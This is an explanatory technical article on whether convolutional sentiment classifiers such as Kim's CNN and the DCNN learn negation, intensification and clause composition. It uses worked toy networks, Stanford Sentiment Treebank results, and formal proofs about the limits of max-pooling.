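# Whether convolutional networks learn negation, intensification and clause composition

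## How a convolutional text classifier works, and the three patterns in question

A convolutional text classifier is a neural network that sorts short texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. It scores every run of a few neighbouring words and keeps only the highest scores. Convolutional networks (CNNs) came from computer vision, where they apply the same procedure to patches of an image. The usual reference point for sentences is the one-layer design in Yoon Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), which beat the best earlier results on four of seven benchmarks.

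Kim's network has no built-in grammar or list of negating words, and learns only from labelled sentences. Researchers have tested whether that is enough for it to learn how "not" reverses a judgement, how "very" strengthens one and how two clauses combine, mostly in experiments between 2014 and 2020. By 2026, transformer language models, in which the representation of each word can depend on every other word in the text, had replaced such classifiers as the standard tool for judging sentiment. The one-layer CNN is still used as a baseline that takes little compute, and it is one of the few text networks whose whole calculation fits on a page.

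### The calculation, step by step

The network first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers (300 of them in Kim's case). Kim used vectors trained on 100 billion words of Google News with word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. This is a problem for sentiment because "good" and "bad" appear in nearly the same contexts. In Kim's fixed vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good". When he let training on sentiment labels adjust the vectors, the nearest neighbour became "terrible". The neighbours of "n't" (the tail of "didn't") had included words as odd as "ireland", but after the adjustment the nearest were "not" and "never". So some of what a CNN learns about negation may already be in its word vectors, before any filter is applied.

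A filter is a set of learned weights that gives a score to each n-gram, that is, each run of $h$ neighbouring words, where $h$ is the filter width. Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th word and split the filter into slices $\mathbf{f}^{(1)}, \dots, \mathbf{f}^{(h)}$, one per word position. The score of the n-gram that starts at word $i$ is

$$s_i = \mathbf{f}^{(1)} \cdot \mathbf{x}_i + \mathbf{f}^{(2)} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i+1} + \dots + \mathbf{f}^{(h)} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i+h-1} + b$$

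The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and $b$ is a constant, the same for every n-gram. A filter's score for an n-gram is therefore the sum of one score per word position. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) used this to analyze trained filters in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. One filter, from a network for product reviews, gave "poorly designed junk" a score of 7.31, of which "poorly" contributed 5.47, "designed" 0.97 and "junk" 0.87. "Poorly" would have contributed the same 5.47 if a different word had followed it.

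Then comes max-pooling. For each filter $j$ the network keeps the highest score that the filter reaches anywhere in the sentence, and replaces it by zero if it is negative:

$$p_j = \max\left(0,\ \max_i s_{ij}\right)$$

Everything else goes: the lower scores, and also the place where the highest one occurred. Kim used 100 filters each of widths 3, 4 and 5, so a sentence of any length ends up as a pooled vector $\mathbf{p}$ of 300 numbers. A final linear layer multiplies these by weights and adds them up to one score per class, and the softmax function turns the class scores into probabilities:

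$$\mathbf{o} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c})$$

With two classes, the prediction depends only on $z$, the positive class score minus the negative class score, and the probability of "positive" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts the filters, the final weights and, optionally, the word vectors to make the correct labels more probable.

An invented network small enough to work through by hand can score "the film is not good". Its word vectors have two entries: $(1,0)$ for "good", $(-1,0)$ for "bad", $(0,1)$ for "not" and $(0,0)$ for every other word. It has two filters of width 2, both with $b=0$. The "not good" filter has weights $(0,2)$ for the left word and $(1,0)$ for the right word. The "good" filter has weights $(0,0)$ for the left word and $(2,0)$ for the right.

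The n-grams "the film", "film is" and "is not" score 0 on both filters. On "not good", the "not good" filter scores $2+1=3$ and the "good" filter scores $0+2=2$, so the pooled vector is $(3,2)$. Suppose the final layer adds the "good" score, subtracts the "not good" score, and subtracts a constant of 0.5. Then $z = 2-3-0.5 = -1.5$, and the probability of "positive" is 0.18. Without "not", the n-gram "is good" scores 1 on the "not good" filter and 2 on the "good" filter, which gives $z = 2-1-0.5 = 0.5$ and a probability of 0.62. Both classifications are correct, so on this evidence the network handles negation.

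### Negation, intensification and clause composition

A negator's scope is the part of the sentence whose meaning it changes. Negators include "not", "never" and less obvious words such as "hardly", which the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) lists with the other two. Scope can be long, as in this example from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013): "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". The negation extends to the last word, and "intelligent" comes ten words after "doesn't", so no filter of width 5 can cover both.

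Negation can weaken a judgement without reversing it. Socher and colleagues, citing the linguistic literature, point out that "The movie was not terrible" means the film was less bad than a terrible one, which leaves open whether it was good. Similarly, "not bad" is usually fainter praise than "good".

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) measured how far negators move a judgement of sentiment in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*. They collected ratings for 1,621 single words and 1,586 phrases built from them. People saw four terms at a time and chose the most positive and the most negative. Ten people judged each set, and their choices were converted into scores from −1 to 1. Negators lowered positive words by 0.926 on average and raised negative words by 0.791. On this two-unit scale, an average shift of that size takes even a very negative word close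 to the middle.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared their ratings with two rules of thumb from older sentiment software. One changes a word's score $s$ to $-s$, and the other moves it a fixed amount towards the opposite pole. Neither rule fits the ratings. "Easy", "good" and "better" have similar scores on their own (0.598, 0.556 and 0.486), but "never easy" scores −0.112, "never good" −0.542 and "never better" 0.666. To learn negation as people use it, a network would need to learn a general tendency and many exceptions, and a correct answer on "not good" tests only a small part of that.

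Intensification changes a word's strength. Intensifiers such as "very" and "extremely" strengthen the word they modify, and downtoners such as "slightly" and "fairly" weaken it. These effects are much smaller than those of negation. In the same ratings, degree adverbs moved positive words by an average of 0.201 in either direction, and negative words by 0.166. In more than a third of the phrases, the change was too small for people to notice reliably. The direction can also vary with the word modified. For example, "certainly" made "important" more positive but "hope" less positive. "Less" lowered positive words by 0.835, so it behaves like a negator even though it looks like a downtoner.

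Intensification is a relation between two words, as in "very bad". Some words, such as "terrible", are strong on their own, and a filter that gives "terrible" a very high score has only learned about that one word. Testing whether a network has learned intensification requires comparing "very bad" with "bad" and "very good" with "good". Adding "very" should make "bad" more negative and "good" more positive. A classifier with only two classes can be just as accurate without learning this, since "good" and "very good" carry the same label. The evidence then has to come from its probabilities, or from a network trained on finer labels.

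Clause composition is how the meanings of two or more clauses combine into the meaning of a sentence. When the clauses agree ("the acting is superb and the story is moving"), adding up the favourable words is enough to judge the sentiment. This fails for a contrastive sentence, which joins clauses of opposite polarity, usually with "but" or "although". "The acting is superb but the story is dull" and "the story is dull but the acting is superb" contain the same words yet leave different impressions, because "but" gives more weight to what follows it. "Although" gives less weight to the clause it introduces.

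### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Most of the experiments on these patterns use the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences that Socher and colleagues published in 2013. They ran 10,662 excerpts of film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes through a parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested phrases. The parser split some excerpts, which resulted in 11,855 sentences with 215,154 different phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence would not influence their ratings. The ratings clustered at five points on the slider, and the researchers reduced them to five classes.

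SST is useful here because it labels phrases as well as sentences. An ordinary review corpus has one label per text, whereas SST has human ratings for "good", "not good" and the whole sentence around them, so an experimenter can check whether a negator changed the rating and by how much. Clauses are labelled too. In a sentence that says a film has "slow and repetitive parts" but "just enough spice", each clause has its own label, as does the whole sentence. SST also has a fixed split of 8,544 training, 1,101 development and 2,210 test sentences, and a two-class version that leaves out the neutral ones, which makes results from different laboratories roughly comparable.

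Kim's best CNN classified 88.1 per cent of the two-class test sentences correctly, against 85.4 per cent for Socher and colleagues' own network, which combines word vectors along the parse tree. These results, from 2013 and 2014, are weak evidence about composition. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wallace (2015) trained on whole sentences only and compared a CNN of Kim's type with a support vector machine, a standard classifier without hidden layers. The support vector machine reached 80.5 per cent using counts of single words and word pairs, and 83.3 per cent when the average of the sentence's word vectors was added. The CNN reached 85.5 per cent, only about two points more than a method that mostly counts words. The hard cases are also few. Using a strict definition, Socher and colleagues found 131 sentences with contrasting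 parts around "but" in the test set, about 6 per cent of it, so a classifier could get many of them wrong and still score well.

### Right about "not good" for the wrong reason

The invented network from above shows what can hide behind a correct answer. Here it is on four sentences:

| Sentence | "not good" filter | "good" filter | $z$ | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film is good | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
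| the film is not good | 3 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| the film is bad | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| the film is not bad | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

In this network, "not" pushes the prediction toward negative whatever follows it, so the network rates "not bad" as more negative than "bad" when it should rate it as less negative. The network has in effect learned only that reviews containing "not" tend to be negative.

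Reviewers negate more often when they dislike something, as Christopher Potts described in 2010. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, add that negative reviews in English contain more positive words than negative words, and that negations commonly accompany those positive words. "Not good" is therefore a typical way to complain, and training can reward a network for treating "not" as one more unfavourable word. Socher and colleagues tested their models on 21 positive sentences and their negations. To check whether the models simply turned negative at any negation, they also tested them on negated negative sentences. Without this second kind of test, an experiment cannot show whether a network has learned negation or only treats "not" as unfavourable.

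### Encode, respond to, use

"The network learns negation" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the network encodes negation, meaning that the pattern can be read from its internal values. The usual evidence is a probe, a small extra classifier that researchers train to predict a property from those values, such as whether the sentence is negated. Belinkov (2021) reviews the problems with this method in *Probing Classifiers*. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples, so it needs to be compared with a probe trained on random labels. Probes also do surprisingly well on networks with random weights, so an untrained network is a necessary baseline. Passing these controls still leaves open whether the network uses what the probe found. In the invented network, for example, subtracting half the value of the "good" filter from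 the value of the "not good" filter gives 0 for the two plain sentences in the table and 1 or 2 for the two negated ones. The pooled vector therefore encodes negation in these four sentences, even though the network gets "not bad" wrong.

A stronger claim is that some unit responds to negation, meaning that its value changes when negation is present. Testing this requires pairs of sentences that differ in negation and as little else as possible. The "not good" filter passes an easy version of the test, since its value rises whenever "not" is added to one of the sentences in the table. But in "the film is good, not long", where "not" doesn't negate "good", "not long" still raises the filter's value to 2 and the network classifies the favourable sentence as negative. The filter is therefore responding to the word "not" rather than to negation. Trained filters reported to fire on "not" or "too"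 may also be responding only to those words, unless the reports include tests that vary the surrounding words.

Most people who say that a network has learned negation mean that it uses negation, so that its predictions depend on it. Showing this requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which means switching off a part of the network and seeing how the prediction changes. In a one-layer CNN the final layer is linear, so setting $p_j$ to zero changes the score of class $k$ by exactly $W_{kj}\,p_j$. Without its "not good" filter, the invented network calls "not good" positive, so the prediction does depend on the filter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing the internals of language models, gives three tests for any supposed feature: whether removing it removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether its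 effects stay confined to the concept. The "not good" filter fails the third test, because removing it also raises the score of "good" without any negation.

Recent work on larger networks gives reason to treat the claims separately. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in a language model. Intervening on the features that best matched the probe's weights flipped the model's behaviour in 6.1 per cent of cases, compared with 17.6 per cent for features chosen by taking into account how active they were. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image networks that count objects, a probe recovers little about the count from some internal values, even though swapping those values changes the answer. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a network ignores a pattern.

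An ablation that switches off a single filter may change little even if the network does use negation. Kim's network is trained with dropout, which sets a random half of its pooled values to zero at each training step and keeps filters from depending on one another. This probably spreads the network's evidence over many filters.

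## What filters and max-pooling can and cannot represent

Part of the question can be answered without training a network. If two sentences produce the same pooled vector under every possible setting of the weights, no amount of training data will make the network classify them differently. If some setting of the weights gives the right answers without using word order, right answers alone don't show that a trained network uses word order. Both situations occur with negation and are easiest to see in a network whose filters have width 1. This case matters in practice because a 2018 heat-map study looked for negation in a network with filters of this width.

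### Width 1: same words, same prediction

A filter of width 1 scores one word at a time, and its score for "good" is the same wherever "good" stands. Write $s_j(w)$ for the score that filter $j$ gives to the word $w$, and $S$ for the set of words that occur in the sentence. Max-pooling leaves

$$p_j = \max\left(0,\ \max_{w \in S} s_j(w)\right)$$

This formula doesn't depend on the order of the words or how often each occurs. Two sentences with the same set of words therefore get the same value from every filter, and so the same pooled vector and the same prediction. Examples are "good, not bad" and "bad, not good", "very good but slow" and "good but very slow", and the two versions of the sentence about superb acting and a dull story. Adding filters doesn't help, nor does adding layers after pooling, because those layers receive identical inputs.

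*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves a more general version of this argument for networks that pool over the neighbours of a node in a graph. With a suitable scoring function, max-pooling can preserve which distinct elements a collection contains, but it discards everything else. For a sentence, one filter per vocabulary word would be enough to record exactly which words occur. In practice a network has far fewer filters, and each takes its value from one word. *PointNet* (2016), which applies max-pooling to points in three-dimensional space, calls the inputs that determine the maxima the "critical point set". In a width-1 text network with 300 filters, at most 300 words can belong to this set, and deleting any other word leaves the pooled output unchanged.

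The proof requires a word to have the same vector in every position. Kim's network meets this condition, but many convolutional translation systems do not, because they add a second learned vector that marks the word's place in the sentence. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2016), in *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation*, found that these position vectors made a large difference to a single-layer network translating German into English, raising its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 20.1 to 29.9.

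### Reversing "good" and "bad" without word order

A width-1 network can still get negation right on short phrases. For example, it could have three filters, C, D and E, and an output layer that adds C and D and subtracts E. For "good", "bad" and "not", in that order, C scores 6, 0 and 6, D scores 0, 3 and 2, and E scores 0, 0 and 4. All other words score 0. A total above 4.5 counts as positive.

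| Phrase | C | D | E | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | positive |
| bad | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | negative |
| not good | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | negative |
| not bad | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | positive |
| good, not bad | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | positive |
| bad, not good | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | positive |

The first four rows are correct. "Not" lowers the total for "good" by 2 and raises the total for "bad" by 2, and the moderate values even resemble the use of "not bad" as faint praise. The last row is wrong, as it must be, by the proof, if the row above it is right.

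Max-pooling makes this possible because the effect of adding "not" depends on the other words in the sentence. Adding "not" raises filter $j$ by $\max(0,\ s_j(\text{not}) - p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the filter's maximum over the other words. "Good" already gives C a value of 6, so "not" adds nothing to C and the subtraction through E dominates. "Bad" leaves C at 0, so "not" adds the full 6. A classifier that adds up one number per word cannot do this, because it would have to give "bad" a higher number than "good" to get "not good" and "not bad" right, and a lower one to get "good" and "bad" right on their own.

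So a width-1 network with max-pooling can combine words in a way that a plain word count cannot, but only based on whether both words occur in the same sentence. It wrongly classifies "The film is bad, not long" as positive, with a score of 5, and "The film is good, not long" as negative, with a score of 4. But it correctly reverses "good" even when "not" appears twenty words earlier, because the distance between the words does not affect the score.

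This weakens Socher and colleagues' control, the test on negated negative sentences, because the three-filter network would pass it on phrases like those in the table. A test that this network would fail needs sentences in which the same words occur in a different order, or in which the negator applies to something else.

### What a second and a third word add

A filter of width 2 can respond only when one particular word directly follows another. For example, if "not" scores 2 in the first position, "good" scores 2 in the second, everything else scores 0, and the constant is −3, then "not good" scores $2+2-3=1$. "Not bad" and "very good" each score −1, "good not" scores −3, and max-pooling turns all of these into 0. The constant keeps either word alone from raising the score above zero. The "not good" filter in the earlier invented network had no such constant, so it responded to "not" whatever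 word came next.

This filter separates the pair that filters of width 1 could not. Its value is 1 on "bad, not good" and 0 on "good, not bad", and the output layer can turn that difference into opposite predictions. The same method gives filters for "very good", "very bad" and "superb but".

The filter does not activate when another word separates "not" from "good". "Not very good" contains the two-word sequences "not very" and "very good", which score −1 each. A filter of width 3 can detect the phrase if "not" scores 2 in the first or the second position, "good" scores 2 in the third, and the constant is again −3.

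| Phrase | Width-2 filter | Width-3 filter |
|---|---|---|
| is not good | 1 | 1 |
| is not very good | 0 | 1 |
| is not only good | 0 | 1 |
| is not a very good | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the wider filter makes a new error by treating "not only good" like "not very good", although "not only good" usually introduces further praise. A score of −2 for "only" in the middle position would prevent this, so the weights can express the exception if training supplies examples of it. The fourth row needs a filter of width 4, because a filter of width $h$ can join a negator to a word with at most $h-2$ words between them.

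Within its window, a filter also adds up one score per word position, so its totals for "never good" and "not better" sum to the same amount as its totals for "never better" and "not good". A single filter therefore cannot score above zero on the first two phrases and at zero or below on the other two. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's raters took "never better" as high praise. A network can use a separate filter for this phrase, but each such exception uses up some of its filters.

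### Negators at a distance

A filter of width 4 can cover a negator and a scope of average length in the customer-service tweets that *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) analysed for negation. Scopes there averaged 2.9 words or punctuation marks, in sentences that averaged 13.6. Kim's widest filters cover 5. Film reviews may well differ from these tweets, though, and some scopes are much longer than average. In Socher and colleagues' sentence about "intelligent humor", the stretch from "doesn't" to "intelligent" is 11 words long.

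Stacking layers lengthens the reach. Each filter in the second layer takes as input the outputs of the first layer at $h$ neighbouring positions. Those outputs come from windows that each start one word after the last, so together they cover $h-1$ words more than a single window. Every further layer adds another $h-1$. With $L$ layers of width $h$, the reach is

$$R = 1 + L(h-1)$$

Covering the 11 words above requires five layers of width 3, or three of width 5, which reach 13 words. Many systems treat the comma as a word and split "doesn't" into "does" and "n't", which makes the stretch 12 items long and requires a sixth layer of width 3. Gehring and colleagues also give 11 words for five layers of width 3, and *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) gives 25 for six layers of width 5. The reach grows much faster when filters leave gaps between their inputs and the gaps double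 from layer to layer. *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a review of the field, gives the reach in this case as $1 + (2^L-1)(h-1)$, so three such layers of width 3 reach 15 words.

Sufficient reach makes information from distant words available to a network, but does not guarantee that the network uses it. Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Why Self-Attention?*, tested whether convolutional networks do so in English-to-German translation. German verbs must agree with their subjects in number, so the researchers gave each network a correct translation and a copy with the wrong verb form, and counted how often it assigned the correct one a higher probability. When subject and verb were more than ten words apart, a convolutional network whose output side could draw on the 8 preceding words was right in 81.1 per cent of cases. Accuracy rose to 84.9 per cent with 16 words and 91.3 per cent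 with 48. A recurrent network, which reads the words one after another and carries a memory forward, reached 95.1 per cent.

Accuracy rose with reach, as the formula would suggest. But the convolutional network also did worse than the recurrent one at distances well within its reach, so reach was not the whole problem. Even at distances beyond its reach, the network with the shortest reach did far better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, probably because it could also take the subject's number from the English sentence. The test involved agreement in translation rather than negation, and these networks have no max-pooling over the sentence, but the result is still a reason not to treat the formula as a prediction of what a network will get right.

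### Filters as pattern matchers

A filter can also be described as a pattern that is matched against each position in a sentence. *SoPa* (Schwartz, Thomson and Smith, 2018), short for "soft patterns", made this description exact with a model that consists of weighted finite-state automata. Each automaton has a row of states with scored moves between them. From each state, it can read a word and advance to the next state, read a word and stay where it is, or advance without reading anything. Staying in place lets the pattern match text with extra words in it, and advancing without reading lets it match text with words missing.

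To get a CNN, Schwartz and colleagues removed the staying move and the move that reads nothing. They then added up the scores along the path, one for each word position, and took the highest total over all places in the sentence. This is the same calculation as a one-layer CNN with max-pooling. Such a network is therefore a collection of automata that can only move forward, one word per step, and each matches runs of one fixed length. The equivalence holds for filters that add up their inputs, as Kim's do, but not for a filter that passes the whole window through a small network of its own.

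For negation, what matters is the missing move. An automaton for "not good" that can stay in place after reading "not" will match "not very good", "not a very good" and longer versions with the same few weights, where the CNN needs further filters or greater width. Its staying move can also have a very low score for punctuation. That would come close to a rule of thumb which the survey *Sentiment Analysis* describes as common: the scope of a negator runs from the next word to the next punctuation mark or the end of the sentence. A one-layer CNN can follow that rule only as far as its filters are wide. (The rule has its own faults. In the sentence about intelligent humor it ends the scope at the comma after "cleverness".)

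Leaving out the extra moves made little difference to accuracy when Schwartz and colleagues compared versions of their model on whole sentences from the two-class SST. All the versions added up raw scores. The version with both extra moves classified 84.8 per cent of the 1,821 test sentences correctly. The version without the staying move reached 84.6 per cent, and the version with neither move, which is equivalent to a CNN with several filter widths, reached 85.0 per cent. A difference of 0.2 points is about four sentences.

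The ability to skip words thus had no visible effect on accuracy. It may still help with negation, since average accuracy over SST hardly reflects the hard cases. The separate baseline CNN scored 82.2 per cent, almost three points below the version of the paper's own model that is also equivalent to a CNN. Evidently, two networks of the same kind can differ in accuracy by more than the differences used to support most claims about architecture.

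### Which sets of sentences a convolutional network can pick out

Formal language theory studies which sets of strings a given kind of machine can recognise, meaning it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, studied this for several neural networks, including a CNN with one layer of filters, max-pooling and a yes-or-no output. To get clear-cut answers, he let all the weights grow without limit. Every filter value then ends up at one of two extremes, and the network behaves like a logical circuit.

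Merrill proved that such a CNN can recognise every strictly local language, meaning any set of strings whose n-grams all appear on a list of permitted n-grams. The construction gives each forbidden n-gram its own filter, and the output layer rejects the string if any filter detects its n-gram. Such a CNN can therefore implement a sentiment rule such as "reject any sentence that contains 'not good' or 'not very good'".

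However, the theorem doesn't limit how many filters a network may need. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million word pairs, and Kim's network has 300 filters. It has to rely on similar words having similar vectors, so that one filter can serve many pairs. Training may also fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) trained 20,910 models, mostly recurrent networks and transformers, on 15 artificial tasks. On some tasks, models that fitted their training data perfectly never generalized to longer inputs, however much data they got.

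Merrill proved that a one-layer CNN recognises fewer sets of strings than a machine with a fixed, finite memory. For example, the CNN cannot recognise the set of strings of a's and b's that contain exactly one b. In a long string with two b's too far apart for any filter to cover both, changing one b to an a leaves the surroundings of the other unchanged. Each filter therefore has the same maximum as before, and the network gives both strings the same output, although only the second is in the set. A machine with a finite memory can recognise this set by storing whether it has read no b, one b or more than one.

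Merrill warns that real networks can learn strategies that his limit of infinite weights excludes, and he found some in his own experiments on recurrent networks. This proof doesn't depend on the limit, because the two pooled vectors are identical for any weights. It means that a one-layer CNN cannot reliably count negators. Adding a second "not" far from the first, with the same words around it, doesn't change the pooled vector, even where the second cancels the first. In ordinary prose the surrounding words usually differ, which gives the network some information, but not a count of the negators.

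The counterexample and the same-words proof are two cases of one argument. If two sentences contain the same set of n-grams of length $h$, every filter of width $h$ or less has the same maximum on both. Here are two sentences that share all their runs of five words:

- Critics who say it is not funny are in fact wrong and critics who say it is funny are in fact right.
- Critics who say it is funny are in fact wrong and critics who say it is not funny are in fact right.

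The first sentence argues that the film is funny, and the second argues that it isn't. Kim's network, with filter widths of 3, 4 and 5, must give them the same probability whatever it has learned. Filters of width 6 could distinguish them, since only the first sentence contains "not funny are in fact wrong", but adding a few more words after "are" would make them indistinguishable again.

Adding layers doesn't remove the limit if the only pooling step is a maximum over the whole sentence. The prediction then depends on which runs of $1+L(h-1)$ words occur, so there is a longer pair of sentences that the network cannot distinguish. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (2020) reports no known formal results on deep convolutional networks but describes extra layers as unlikely to add much. The argument here supports that view for this design. It does not carry over directly to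 networks that pool between layers and keep several values in order, as one 2014 sentence model does.

These networks cannot check that "not" comes before "good" at an arbitrary distance. Max-pooled filters give the output layer a list of n-grams, and if both words are surrounded by enough identical filler, swapping them leaves the set of n-grams unchanged. The limitation lies in this input rather than in the output layer. *From Formal Language Theory to Statistical Learning* (2025) shows that a linear classifier can handle rules about words in a given order, with any number of other words in between, if its input lists which ordered pairs occur.

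A one-layer CNN can easily detect "not good" but can only approximate the detection of "not" followed much later by "good". Transformers have roughly the opposite difficulty. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Models in which each symbol could attend to all earlier ones, with no marking of position, learned to recognise an "a" followed at some distance by a "b", but failed to generalise when the "b" had to come immediately after the "a". When the models also had a separate form of attention limited to the immediately preceding symbol, they learned to recognise both patterns.

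## The 2014 sentence model and its filters for "not" and "too"

The two sentences about critics and funny films get the same prediction because max-pooling discards the order in which a filter's high scores occur. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom, 2014) proposed the Dynamic Convolutional Neural Network (DCNN), which keeps some of this order. The paper appeared four months before Kim's and is an early source of the claim that convolutional filters learn negation.

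### Keeping the k highest scores in order

Max-pooling keeps only the highest score from each filter, while k-max pooling keeps the $k$ highest scores in their original order. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) gives an example with $k=2$, in which the scores 3, 1, 5, 2 become 3, 5.

This is enough to separate the two sentences about critics. Suppose a filter of width 2 scores 3 on "not funny", 2 on "fact wrong" and at most 1.5 on every other word pair. Max-pooling gives 3 for both sentences. With $k=2$, the first sentence gives (3, 2) because "not funny" comes before "fact wrong", and the second gives (2, 3) because the order is reversed. The output layer has a separate weight for each position in the list, so it can classify the two sentences differently. Pooling with $k=2$ can also keep a filter's response to a second "not",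 which max-pooling discards.

The DCNN alternates layers of filters with this kind of pooling. After the last layer $k$ is fixed, so that the output layer always receives the same number of values. In earlier layers, $k$ depends on the number of words $s$, the number of layers $L$ and the position $l$ of the layer:

$$k_l = \max\left(k_{top},\ \left\lceil \frac{L-l}{L}\, s \right\rceil\right)$$

Here $k_{top}$ is the fixed value for the last layer, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. In the paper's example, an 18-word sentence passes through three layers with $k_{top}=3$, so $k$ is 12, then 6, then 3. The reasoning is that a simple pattern such as a positive word can occur many times in a sentence, but a second-layer pattern such as a negated phrase can occur fewer times, so recording it takes fewer values.

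Pooling between layers could let the network relate distant phrases. A second-layer filter combines neighbouring values in the pooled list, and these may come from opposite ends of the sentence if everything between them scored low. The network for the two-class SST had two layers, with filters of width 7 and 5, which would reach 11 words if stacked without pooling. The DCNN pads each sentence with zeros at both ends, so a sentence of 19 words, the average length in this dataset, yields 25 first-layer scores per filter. The pooling rule keeps 10 of them. Five neighbouring scores in the pooled list may come from adjacent positions and cover 11 words, or they may have all 15 discarded scores between them and span the whole sentence.

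The reach therefore varies between sentences, depending on which scores are low. It doesn't amount to a representation of scope. The pooled list omits the distances between its entries, so if "not" and a later "good" end up as neighbours, the second layer receives the same values whether 8 or 15 words separated them. It also receives no sign that a new clause began between them, unless the boundary itself scored highly.

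### Accuracy on the treebank

Kalchbrenner and colleagues compared the DCNN with several other classifiers on SST. The percentages are of test sentences classified correctly:

| Model | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| DCNN | 86.8 | 48.5 |
| Socher and colleagues' tree network | 85.4 | 45.7 |
| Naive Bayes on words and word pairs | 83.1 | 41.9 |
| Sum of word vectors | 80.5 | 42.4 |
| One layer of filters with max-pooling | 77.1 | 37.4 |

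Naive Bayes classifies a sentence by how often its words or word pairs occur in each class. The fourth model adds up the word vectors, so it ignores word order. The DCNN beat it by 6.3 percentage points on the two-class task, or about 115 of the 1,821 test sentences.

The last result is the most surprising, because a network with filters did worse than one that ignores word order. Kalchbrenner and colleagues thought this was probably because max-pooling discards most of the sentiment in the sentence. But Kim got 82.7 per cent from a network that also had one layer, max-pooling and randomly initialised word vectors. He attributed the difference to capacity, since his network had several filter widths and many more filters. It closed 5.6 points of the 9.7-point gap between the bottom and top rows with the same pooling.

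That leaves the DCNN 4.1 points ahead when both networks start from random word vectors. k-max pooling may explain the gap, but later evidence gives this little support. Zhang and Wallace compared max-pooling with k-max pooling for $k$ of 5, 10, 15 and 20 in a network of Kim's type, keeping everything else fixed. Max-pooling, which keeps a single value, consistently worked best. However, they tested only one layer, so the comparison doesn't address the main argument for the DCNN, which is that a second filter can combine the values that pooling keeps.

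The paper also tested the DCNN on sorting questions from the TREC dataset into six types, such as questions about people, places or numbers. With only one layer of filters, the DCNN reached 93.0 per cent accuracy, against 84.4 for the max-pooling network. A large advantage can therefore arise without a second layer that relates distant phrases, and the advantage on film reviews may have had the same source. Kalchbrenner and colleagues gave no separate accuracy for negated sentences, which might have helped to settle the matter.

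### The two lists

The evidence about negation comes from an inspection of the first layer in the two-class SST network. This layer has 288 filters of width 7. Kalchbrenner and colleagues took all the 7-grams in the validation and test sentences, ranked them by the score that each filter gave them, and printed the top five for four filters. They labelled two of the filters "positive" and "negative", and the other two "not" and "too". These are the lists for "not" and "too", with punctuation marks counted as words:

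| "Not" filter | "Too" filter |
|---|---|
| n't have any huge laughs in its | , too dull and pretentious to be |
| no movement , no , not much | either too serious or too lighthearted , |
| n't stop me from enjoying much of | too slow , too long and too |
| not that kung pow is n't funny | feels too formulaic and too familiar to |
| not a moment that is not false | is too predictable and too self conscious |

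Kalchbrenner and colleagues also reported filters for "all", "or", "with...that" and "as...as", but did not print examples. They concluded that the filters learn patterns with syntactic, semantic or structural significance, as well as particular n-grams.

Every 7-gram in the first list contains a negator, so the filter clearly responds to some uses of "not". But the first 7-gram is a complaint, the third is praise, and in the fourth the reviewer uses two negations to concede that the film *Kung Pow* is funny. A high value from this filter therefore does not show whether the reviewer liked the film. If the network reverses judgements, it must do so by combining this value with others, in the second layer or at the output. The paper shows no examples from the second layer.

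The design of the filters suggests a simpler reading of both lists, in which each filter adds up occurrences of a word. Each first-layer filter in the DCNN takes in only one of the 48 entries in each word vector, whereas a filter in Kim's network takes in all 300. (The DCNN has six filters for each entry, which makes 288.) To score a 7-gram, a DCNN filter multiplies one number per word by a weight and adds up the seven products. If "not" has a high value in this entry, it raises the score at every position that has a positive weight, and a second "not" can raise it further. Three of the five 7-grams in the first list contain more than one negator, and four of the five in the second list contain "too" more than once. Such repetition is unusual in ordinary sentences, but we would expect it if the filters add up occurrences. A filter for "not" followed by a judgement would be less likely to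 give such repetition a high score.

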